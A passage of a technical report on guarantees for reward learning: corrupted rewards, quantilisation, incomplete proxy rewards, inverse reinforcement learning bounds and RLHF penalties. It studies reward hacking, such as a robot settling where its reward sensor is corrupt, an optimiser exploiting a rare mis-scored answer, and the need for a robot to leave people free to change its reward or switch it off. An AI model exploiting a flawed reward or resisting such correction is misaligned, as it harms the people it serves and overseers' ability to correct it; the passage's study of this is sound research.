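Under these assumptions they examine two agents. Each starts with a probability for every possible world and updates these probabilities as it learns. One maximises the observed reward, so it stays in the shower. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects, which is close to what Russell recommends. Both can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that aren't known to be safe, even if only two of those states are corrupt.

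In a mansion with 200 rooms, the robot can walk between any two in a minute. It visits every room, notes the readings and settles in the room with the highest expected true reward, say the library. In another possible world, every room gives the same reading as before, but the library is worth only 1/200 and the room with the lowest reading is worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt in that world, so it meets the assumptions. The robot stays in the library there too, and loses 0.995 reward per minute forever.

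This robot's reasoning is sound. It gave that world a low probability, and no agent can do better on average under the robot's initial probabilities. The regret is so high because the theorem concerns the worst world in the class. But if the robot is in that world, it can't discover its mistake, because its only evidence about the library comes from the sensor there, which always shows the same number.

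### Feedback from other places

The robot could check the library's reading if it could learn about the library from somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In their model, the agent sees a report on the reward of another randomly chosen state, and the report's reliability depends on the agent's own state.

Suppose a robot can visit two rooms, a bathroom and a library, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the robot observes 0 in the bathroom and 1 in the library. The true values of the bathroom and library could then be (0, 1), or (0, 0) if the library is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the bathroom is. With decoupled feedback, the robot hears about both rooms in each place. If it hears (0, 1) in both, the true values must be (0, 1), because otherwise both rooms would have to be corrupt.

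The general condition is that the robot can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q reports, at most q can be wrong, so the majority is right. The robot then learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, at most

4 × D × A^(2D) × S³ steps

where D is the diameter, A the number of actions and S the number of states. For the simplified house with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, this is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 670 billion years at one step per minute. The proof lets the robot wander at random until it has heard every report in every place, so a robot that planned its route should need far less time.

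After that, the robot can run UCRL2 with the correct reward and have sublinear regret. The Bayesian agent from the mansion now has sublinear regret too. If its regret grew linearly in some world, its average regret over all worlds would eventually exceed that of the robot that explores first and then runs UCRL2. This is impossible, because the Bayesian agent has the lowest average regret by definition.

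Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare several ways of teaching an agent. Standard reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. Stories about what people value can meet it, because a story can describe any state and the agent can hear it in many places. A supervisor can also meet it by evaluating situations while the agent is back in a safe laboratory. Inferring the reward from a person's actions is a borderline case, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. If the agent consistently misreads the person in one room, it may have no other evidence about that room.

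The assumption that most places give correct reports is more plausible for faulty sensors than for mistaken people. If the resident wrongly believes that a cleaning product is harmless, the robot will get the same false report in every room and will accept it if it goes by majority vote.

### Choosing at random among good options

Without a second source of feedback, the robot can limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, an idea Jessica Taylor published in 2016. The robot visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold θ, and stays there.

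The bound follows from a short calculation. Let q of the S states be corrupt, and assume that at least a fraction 1 − θ of all states have an observed reward of θ or more. The list then contains at least (1 − θ)S states, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − θ)S). Otherwise the robot earns a true reward of at least θ per minute. No policy can earn more than 1, so

average regret ≤ 1 − θ × (1 − q/((1 − θ)S)).

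A high threshold gives a better reward if the robot picks an honest state, but it shortens the list and makes a corrupt pick more likely. Write u for 1 − θ. The guaranteed reward is then (1 − u)(1 − q/(uS)), which equals 1 + q/S − (u + q/(uS)). It is highest when u = √(q/S), and with this threshold

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

If 1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9 and the bound is 0.19. In the 200-room mansion with two corrupt rooms, at least 20 rooms are above the threshold and at least 18 of those are not corrupt, so the robot earns at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per minute on average. The Bayesian robot could earn as little as 0.005 there. The bound falls to about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and rises to 0.53 if 10% are.

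Random choice helps because the corrupt states are likely to be the ones that a maximiser would pick. If they were scattered at random, there would be no reason to randomise. But an agent that mostly takes the action with the highest observed reward and occasionally acts at random can still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state, particularly if many actions lead there. The quantiliser avoids this by choosing among states rather than actions, so it makes no difference how many actions lead to a state.

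The average of 0.19 combines very different outcomes. In the mansion, up to one robot in ten chooses a corrupt room and may earn nothing for the rest of its life, while the others lose at most 0.1 per minute. This gives a high-probability bound of 0.1 on the gap per minute, with a failure probability of 0.1. The robot never corrects its choice, so the bound on total regret grows linearly with time.

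The theorem also needs all of the following:

- The number of states is finite, and the robot always knows which one it is in.
- It can reach every state from every other, so there are no traps.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states have a reward of at least 0.5.
- At most q states are corrupt, and the designer knows q well enough to set the threshold.
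- The corruption doesn't change over time or in response to what the robot does.

Everitt and colleagues concede that, except in toy problems, agents usually can't stay in any state they like. A cleaning robot, for example, earns its reward by moving around. They therefore define a more general quantiliser that chooses among policies instead of states. It looks for policies that earn their reward in separate sets of states, and favours those that draw on more states. Picking at random from all the high-scoring policies wouldn't work, because thousands of them may visit the same shower. The bound has the same form as before, but it is often much weaker. A robot that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states may have to use a threshold close to 0, which guarantees almost nothing. The method also has to evaluate every policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical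 use.

The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent completed 100 runs of a million steps. The table shows the average true reward, and one column gives what an agent would earn by choosing uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

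| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, and the quantiliser did better in every case. But the quantiliser's results varied widely between runs, as expected, because it makes one random choice and keeps to it. With a single goal tile, its true reward falls from 0.38 to 0.05 as the threshold rises. This is puzzling, because all three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the goal tile and the corrupt tile, so the choice of threshold should make no difference. Everitt and colleagues don't explain this.

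The experiments also don't test the bound, because it applies only if high rewards are common, and at least 20 of the 25 tiles in this grid are worth just 0.1. If high rewards were common, the bound would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 with one corrupt tile and a threshold of 0.8.

### Rewards that leave something out

Quantilisation relies on corrupt states being rare. If a designer forgets to account for the noise a robot makes in its reward, the feedback is wrong in every state where the robot makes noise, and few states with correct feedback may be left to choose from. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of omission.

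In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as cleanliness and quiet, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot's reward, called a proxy, includes only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise this proxy as high as possible.

Suppose the robot's reward includes cleanliness x but not quiet y. The sum x + y can be at most 10, and the resident's utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), so each extra unit of either attribute adds half as much utility as the one before. At the start, x is 0 and y is 5.

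| Cleanliness x | Quiet y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −1.03 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

At first the robot uses spare resources, and the resident benefits. Once these run out, it increases cleanliness by reducing quiet. The reward feedback keeps rising, but the resident's utility falls without limit unless quiet has a lowest possible level.

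Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when this happens. Their condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible worlds at least that good for the person is compact, which here means that it doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility down to u or lower, for any u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids this outcome.

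To see why, suppose the condition holds and consider the set of worlds with utility of at least u. Because the set is compact, one of these worlds has the highest proxy score. From that world, the robot can still take a little more from an omitted attribute and use the resources to raise the proxy further. The new world has a higher proxy score than any world in the set, so it must lie outside the set. A robot that raises its proxy as far as possible therefore ends up with utility below u.

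Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition in many cases. If the resident's utility were x + y, the condition would fail, because the robot could trade quiet for cleanliness forever and the total would stay at 10. The theorem's unlimited losses also require attributes that can get worse without limit. On the household robot's scale from 0 to 100, the loss can't exceed 100, but the robot still has a reason to push whatever the designer forgot towards its lowest possible level.

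The main example is a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed starts out high in diversity and well-being, and the designers reward the system for only two of the four attributes. Whichever two they choose, total utility rises at first and then drops below its starting point.

### Remedies for an incomplete reward

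One remedy is to prevent the robot from changing any attribute that the reward doesn't mention. If quiet has to stay at 5, every gain in the proxy from more cleanliness is an equal gain in utility. But the designer left these attributes out and may not have known that they mattered, so it is hard to tell the robot which attributes not to change.

The alternative is to let the person replace the reward at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the robot might destroy a lot of quiet for a tiny gain in cleanliness before the person can react. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to get as much as possible of the attributes in its reward.

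The person then rewards the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Close to the present state, any efficient increase in this proxy reward also increases utility. In the example, the resident rewards cleanliness while x is below 5. At x = 5 the two attributes matter equally, so the guarantee no longer holds and the resident switches the robot off. The person doesn't need a complete reward function, but they must know which attributes matter most at each point, and the robot must leave them free to change its reward.

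Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each update, the person chooses a proxy with the attributes that matter most and least at that moment, and the robot keeps the others fixed. Each round then moves resources from where they do little good to where they do more. If the utility function has diminishing returns and the resource constraint is suitably smooth and convex, the process converges to the best feasible world. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound how much utility the person could lose along the way.

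With updates alone, the guarantee holds only within some distance of the state at the last update, so the robot's speed multiplied by the time between updates has to stay below that distance. If an upgrade makes the robot ten times faster, the resident has to check on it ten times as often.

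## Bounds when values are learned from demonstrations

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person has to keep rewriting the robot's reward. A robot could instead watch the resident run the house and infer which reward would explain the resident's choices. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it starts from a policy and looks for a reward. The robot then plans with the inferred reward, so a mistake in the inference becomes reward error.

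Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out a test, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved, for whether a reward explains a policy. A reward passes if, in every state, the policy's action leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes all actions equally good. An algorithm therefore needs either a further rule for choosing among rewards or a way to work without identifying the right one.

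### Matching the demonstrator

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a method that doesn't need it. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, each between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the floors of the house are clean, and another might be 1 when the house is quiet. The robot doesn't know the weights, only that their absolute values add up to at most 1.

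For each feature, the robot can work out the discounted total that a policy collects on average. Write μ for the list of these totals and w for the list of weights. The value of a policy is then w · μ, which means each total times its weight, added up. If the resident's totals are μ_E and the robot's are μ,

V(resident) − V(robot) = w · (μ_E − μ)
≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_E − μ‖ ≤ 1 × ε

as long as the distance ‖μ_E − μ‖ is at most ε. The lengths here are ordinary Euclidean ones, and ‖w‖ is at most 1 because the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1.

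The bound holds for every possible set of weights. Suppose the resident's totals are 60 for clean floors and 80 for quiet, and the robot's are 62 and 78. The distance between the two pairs is √8, or about 2.8, so the robot's value is within 2.8 points of the resident's however the resident weighs cleanliness against quiet. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) tightens this bound slightly. The worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference, so the loss in this example is at most 2.

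To find a matching policy, the robot starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the resident beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, adds the best policy for those weights to the list, and repeats until the widest margin is at most ε. Some random mixture of the listed policies then has totals within ε of the resident's. The robot picks one policy from this mixture before it starts work and keeps to it, so the totals match only on average. For example, half of all robots could clean thoroughly but noisily and the other half quietly but poorly, and their average would match a resident who is moderate in both respects.

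The resident's totals have to be estimated too. Abbeel and Ng prove that with k features, the robot's value is at most ε below the resident's with probability at least 1 − δ if it sees at least

m = 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With ten features, γ = 0.99, ε = 3 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 133,000. Each demonstration has to run for nearly six hours, and even then the part that is cut off could add up to 3 points of error. That is 88 years of continuous housework.

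In simulation, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than the bound specifies. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, it came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few. A robot that copied the demonstrator's action in each cell needed many more, because it had to act at random in cells where it had never seen the demonstrator.

The bound also weakens gradually if the features leave out part of the resident's reward. If that part is never larger than 0.01 per minute, it adds at most 2 to the loss.

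The bound compares the robot with the demonstrator, and the proof doesn't require the demonstrator to be rational or even competent. If the resident's own housekeeping has a value of 60 and the best policy has a value of 90, the robot can be 33 points short of the best and still meet a bound of 3. It also can't get much above 63, because matching the totals limits the difference in both directions. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. For that style, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%.

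### A confidence limit on the loss

To do better than the resident, the robot has to know what the resident was trying to achieve. Brown and Niekum bound the robot's loss relative to the best policy for the resident's true reward, using a probability distribution over the rewards the resident might have.

The distribution starts from a prior, which in their work treats all weights as equally likely. The robot updates it using a model of how people choose, called softmax or Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the action's Q-value under the reward being evaluated and c measures how reliably the person picks good actions. With c = 10, an action whose Q-value is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely. With c = 100, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so a single choice that is bad under a reward is strong evidence against that reward.

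The calculation for a given policy then has four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the updated distribution, using a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its probability.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the value of the best policy minus the value of the robot's policy.
3. Sort these losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report a loss slightly beyond the chosen quantile, to allow for chance in the sampling.

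In their grid experiments, the walk had 10,000 steps. They dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth of the rest, which left 495 samples. The 95% quantile of these samples is the 471st smallest loss, but the method reports the 478th to give 95% confidence.

The two percentages mean different things. The quantile reflects uncertainty about what the resident values. Given the demonstrations, there is at most a 5% chance that the robot's policy loses more than the reported amount. The confidence level covers only the error from the random walk, so a longer walk can raise it without new demonstrations. Neither limits the loss in the remaining 5% of cases, where the resident might care a great deal about something the robot ignores.

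Brown and Niekum tested the method in 200 random 9-by-9 grid worlds with eight kinds of terrain and a discount factor of 0.9. They compared it with Syed and Schapire's 2008 bound, an improved version of Abbeel and Ng's. The demonstrations were optimal, so comparing with the resident was the same as comparing with the best policy. The table shows the average bounds and how often they were correct.

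| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Worlds where the true loss was within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum, 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Brown and Niekum, 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, so all three figures in the bottom row are vacuous. The older bound would need about 200 demonstrations to fall below 10 and 23,146 to reach 0.94.

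The test conditions favoured the new method more than real use would. The researchers drew the true weights at random, in line with the uniform prior, and the demonstrator behaved almost exactly as the model with c = 100 assumes. The 98% therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. In another test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With c = 50, the method treated these random actions as deliberate and often gave a bound below the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 still gave accurate bounds. Brown and Niekum leave open how to choose c for a particular person.

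A driving experiment shows why the method needs so little data. In the single demonstration, the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. The table compares three policies with this demonstration, using the new bound and the worst-case bound from the feature totals.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right-hand lane and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
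| Stays on the road but ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy's lane totals differ most from the demonstrator's, and the bound allows for the possibility that the demonstrator cares only about lanes. The Bayesian method also uses the action the demonstrator chose in each situation. A driver who moves out of the way of every car probably dislikes collisions, so the method ranks the policies correctly.

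The 95% limit depends on the robot's model of the resident. If the prior gives the true reward almost no weight, or if the resident makes mistakes that have almost no probability under the softmax model, the loss can exceed the limit much more than 5% of the time. More demonstrations don't necessarily help, because they make the robot more confident in whichever reward is most probable under its model, even if that reward is wrong.

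### Any reward can explain any behaviour

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how they make mistakes, so an agent can't correct for the resident's mistakes by learning both from demonstrations alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The paper makes the robot's task easier by assuming that the robot knows the person's policy perfectly and that the policy doesn't change in response to the robot. It proves that for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner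 that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is enough.

For example, suppose a resident finishes a packet of biscuits every evening and complains about it every morning. Here are four explanations and what a robot might do if it accepted each.

| How the resident chooses | What the resident wants | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly in the morning, but gives in to cravings at night | To eat fewer biscuits | Puts the biscuits out of reach |
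| Always picks the best action | To eat the packet and then complain | Buys more biscuits |
| Always picks the worst action | To do anything else | Prevents both the eating and the complaining |
| By habit, whatever the consequences | Nothing | Anything at all |

All four explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so the robot can't rule any of them out by watching the resident, however long it watches, even though most people would choose the one in the top row. Asking the resident doesn't settle it either, because the answer is also behaviour, and a resident who always picks the worst action would give a misleading answer.

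Because every reward and its negative are still possible, the mirror-image argument by Everitt and colleagues applies here too. The theorem proves that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the maximum, although Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest theory makes things worse when values are learned from demonstrations.

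They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in the bottom three rows of the biscuit table come very close to this minimum. For example, the planner "always picks the best action" takes a few lines of code, and the matching reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else.

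The explanation in the top row needs more detail because it must include how strong the cravings are, when they occur and which of the resident's choices count as mistakes. If it takes 100 bits more than a rival, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely than the rival. The data can't make up for this because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

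Mindermann and Armstrong argue only informally that reasonable explanations are more complex, because they have no definition of a reasonable explanation with which to prove it. They point to how much judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and to the long failure to find a simple theory of human biases. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. But they prove, for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, that an explanation and its opposite have nearly the same length. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the resident wants from what the resident most wants to avoid.

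People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. From this, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about how wishes lead to actions, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. Designers could give a robot some of these assumptions, and psychologists have described many ways in which people err. Softmax is itself a normative assumption, under which people are more likely to choose better actions. This rules out the resident who always picks the worst one.

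Owain Evans and colleagues built a more detailed version, which Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. It infers people's restaurant preferences from their walks through a small town. It allows six possible planners, some of which describe people who set out for a vegetarian café but give in when they pass a doughnut shop. The inference works well because six planners leave few ways to explain a walk. Even so, the data sometimes don't establish whether a person is easily tempted or makes very noisy choices. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning from demonstrations, but any bound on the result has to include an assumption about how people choose.

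### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

No such assumption will be exactly right, so a bound also has to tolerate small errors in it. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumption is slightly wrong. They measure this with a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, and assume that the robot knows the person's policy exactly.

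Some errors, such as using the wrong c in a softmax model, are harmless. The robot then infers the right reward multiplied by a constant, which ranks all policies correctly. A wrong c did matter in Brown and Niekum's experiment, but their method fixes the overall size of the weights, so rescaling can't compensate for the error, and their noisy demonstrator didn't choose by softmax.

A wrong discount factor is much more serious. Suppose a resident who chooses by softmax usually loads the dishwasher before going to bed, and their choices show that loading first is worth 1 more than going straight to bed. One reward that fits gives 1 for loading and 0 for anything else. Another gives −989 for loading and 1,000 for going to bed afterwards. If the robot assumes a discount of 0.99, loading first is also worth −989 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1 under the second reward, so the robot can't tell the two rewards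 apart. But if the resident's discount is really 0.98, the second reward makes loading first worth −989 + 980 = −9, and a planner with that reward and the correct discount would leave the dishes.

The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only if the discount in the shaping formula is correct. Any error in the discount can reverse the ranking if the shaping potentials are large enough, and smaller errors require larger potentials. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error at all, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one if actions affect what happens next. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 is hardly better than choosing a reward at random.

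They prove the same result for errors about what actions do. Suppose 10% of plates break when the resident washes up, and a reward includes 100 for each plate that survives and −900 for each one that breaks. These amounts average zero, so the robot can't tell from the resident's behaviour whether they are part of the reward. If the robot believes 11% of plates break, it expects these amounts to average −10 per plate, which is enough to make it avoid washing up.

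This seems to conflict with a positive result in Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022). *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a robot that has to learn what actions do while it watches an expert who always acts optimally. The robot needs to know both what actions do and what the expert chooses. In the paper's example, an expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure because the treasure is very hard to reach. A robot that doesn't know this would conclude that the expert prefers carrots.

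If the robot can try any action in any state and see what the expert would do there, it needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² observations, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the allowed error. With 20 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and an error of 1 point out of 20, it needs about 260 million observations if the unknown constants are 1, which would take nearly 500 years at one per minute. Lindner and colleagues also give an algorithm that explores the environment on its own and needs no more observations than this in the worst case.

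The two results are compatible because the positive one is about the whole set of rewards that fit the data. It guarantees that the set contains a reward close to the true one, and that every reward in the set is close to some reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. It doesn't determine which of these rewards to use, and Skalse and Abate consider a robot that might use any of them.

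Skalse and Abate also examine small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when the robot has seen only a limited number of demonstrations. Suppose washing up, vacuuming and waiting have rewards of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. With c = 1, a softmax resident chooses them 33.0%, 33.3% and 33.7% of the time. Reversing the rewards reverses the percentages, so a robot whose estimates are off by 0.7 percentage points may infer a reward that ranks every policy in reverse order. They prove that for any model in which the policy depends continuously on the reward, no limit on the error in the policy, however small, guarantees a distance below 1.

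This result is less worrying for a bound on value, because the distance is relative to the stakes, which are very small in this example. A robot that waits all day when the resident would rather it washed up loses 0.02 per minute, or 2 points out of 100. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the results for discounts and for the effects of actions, because the preference they reverse can be arbitrarily large.

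These are all worst-case results, so a single pair of awkward rewards is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward. With a softmax model, a limit on the size of rewards would exclude the dishwasher reward, which has values of −989 and 1,000. If the set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm chooses only from the set, a guarantee for the set becomes a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

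Abbeel and Ng's bound avoids the problem because it doesn't use a model of how the resident chooses. The robot only has to match the resident's feature totals, whatever reward and mistakes produced them. But this works only where the resident has shown the robot what to do. A robot that moves to a house with a different layout, or faces its first burst pipe, has no totals to match, so it has to infer the resident's reward, which requires a model of how the resident chooses.

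## Bounds when values are learned from comparisons

People can judge behaviour they have never demonstrated. A resident who has never dealt with a burst pipe can still say which of two plans for fixing it sounds better. Developers train language models on such judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt. In this report's terms, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy.

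### From choices to a trained model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the usual procedure, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as their example:

1. Developers train a starting model on text.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, people say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward to their choices.
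3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise this learned reward.

The second step needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, under which

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose A over B 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 99.3% of the time if it is higher by 5. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. If people chose A 73 times out of 100, the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. The model is softmax choice between two options, so it includes the assumption about people's mistakes that learning from demonstrations also needs.

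In the third step, the model maximises

average learned reward − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. It takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes an answer than the starting model did, and averages this over the new model's answers. The penalty is there to keep the model near answers that people have judged. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(learned reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this relation to train the model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

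### Where the learned reward is accurate

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, these could be the outputs of the network with its last layer removed. They prove that after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reward differences between the compared answers is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

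where C is a constant. The factor γ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better answer when two answers differ as much as the model allows. If rewards can differ by at most 1, γ is 0.20. If they can differ by 5, it is 0.0066, and the same accuracy takes almost 900 times as many comparisons. People then choose the better answer nearly every time, so their choices contain little information about how much better it is.

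This bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data. If no two compared answers differed in some feature, the estimated weight of that feature could be anything.

The bound on the gap therefore has an extra factor for coverage. Suppose a single feature distinguishes the best policy, and only a share p of the comparisons are between answers that differ in that feature, by 1 each time. The coverage factor is then 1/√p, so n comparisons give the same bound as pn comparisons that all test the feature. If 1% of comparisons test it, the bound is ten times as large as if all of them did. Zhu and colleagues also prove that for a given level of coverage, no method improves on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

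To get this bound, the learner has to be pessimistic. It considers every reward that is plausible given the data, scores each policy by the lowest value any of these rewards gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. The proof uses the three-term split, with this pessimistic value in place of the feedback value. The middle term is zero or less because the learner picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The last term is also zero or less as long as the true reward is among the plausible ones, because a policy's pessimistic value is then no higher than its true value. The gap is therefore at most the first term, which is the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy. To keep this term small, the data have to cover the best policy but not all the bad ones.

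### When the plain estimate fails

Optimising the plain maximum likelihood estimate has no such protection. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-action example, and the actions could be four of the household robot's routines. The resident has compared the top two routines in the table 10,000 times, but vacuuming at night with waiting only once. Suppose the resident chose vacuuming in that single comparison, which had a 27% chance of happening.

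| Routine | True reward | Plain estimate | Lowest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at night and tidy the shelves | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Vacuum at night | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy the shelves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The 10,000 comparisons show accurately that tidying is worth 0.1. The only evidence about vacuuming at night is one misleading choice, so maximum likelihood raises the weight on vacuuming as far as the limit allows. A robot that acts on this estimate vacuums every night and loses 1.0 compared with tidying alone. Repeating the first comparison a million times wouldn't help, since the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any n. The pessimistic robot takes into account that a single choice rules out almost nothing, so it tidies the shelves.

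The theory is less complete for rewards that are not weighted sums of fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but part of the error term does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave open how to remove it. The nonlinear case is more realistic because developers usually train the whole reward network.

### One answer in ten thousand

A reward model can also be very accurate on average and still mislead an optimiser. Suppose the data come from a starting model that gives a particular answer once in every 10,000 responses. The learned reward for this answer is 1 but its true reward is 0, and every other learned reward is correct. The average error is 0.0001, so the reward model would look nearly perfect when tested on fresh answers from the starting model. If the best other answer is worth 0.99, an optimiser still chooses the bad answer every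 time and loses 0.99.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this danger with a coverage coefficient. For each answer, divide the new policy's probability by the starting model's, and then average these ratios over the new policy's answers. The coefficient is 1 for the starting model itself and 10,000 for a policy that always gives the rare answer. A standard inequality then limits the damage:

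average error on the policy's answers ≤ √(coefficient × mean squared error on the starting model's answers)

Here the right-hand side is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which equals the error on the rare answer, so the inequality can't be improved without knowing more about where the errors are.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty grows slowly because it uses the logarithm of each ratio. The penalty for switching entirely to the rare answer is β × ln(10,000), or about 9.2β. Huang and colleagues propose a chi-squared penalty, which uses the ratio itself, so the penalty for the same switch is 10,000β.

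Suppose that every ordinary answer is worth 0.5 and β is 0.05. The best policy then gives the bad answer 69% of the time with the KL penalty and 0.06% of the time with the chi-squared penalty. In general, if rewards range from 0 to R, an answer can become up to about e^(R/β) times as probable as before under KL, and up to about 1 + R/β times under chi-squared. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are 485 million and 21. Quantilisation also works by limiting how much more probable any option can become.

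Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO and combines the two penalties. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant, its gap to any comparator is at most

Ve^(2R) × √(C\*L/n) + βC\* + V²e^(4R) × L/(βn)

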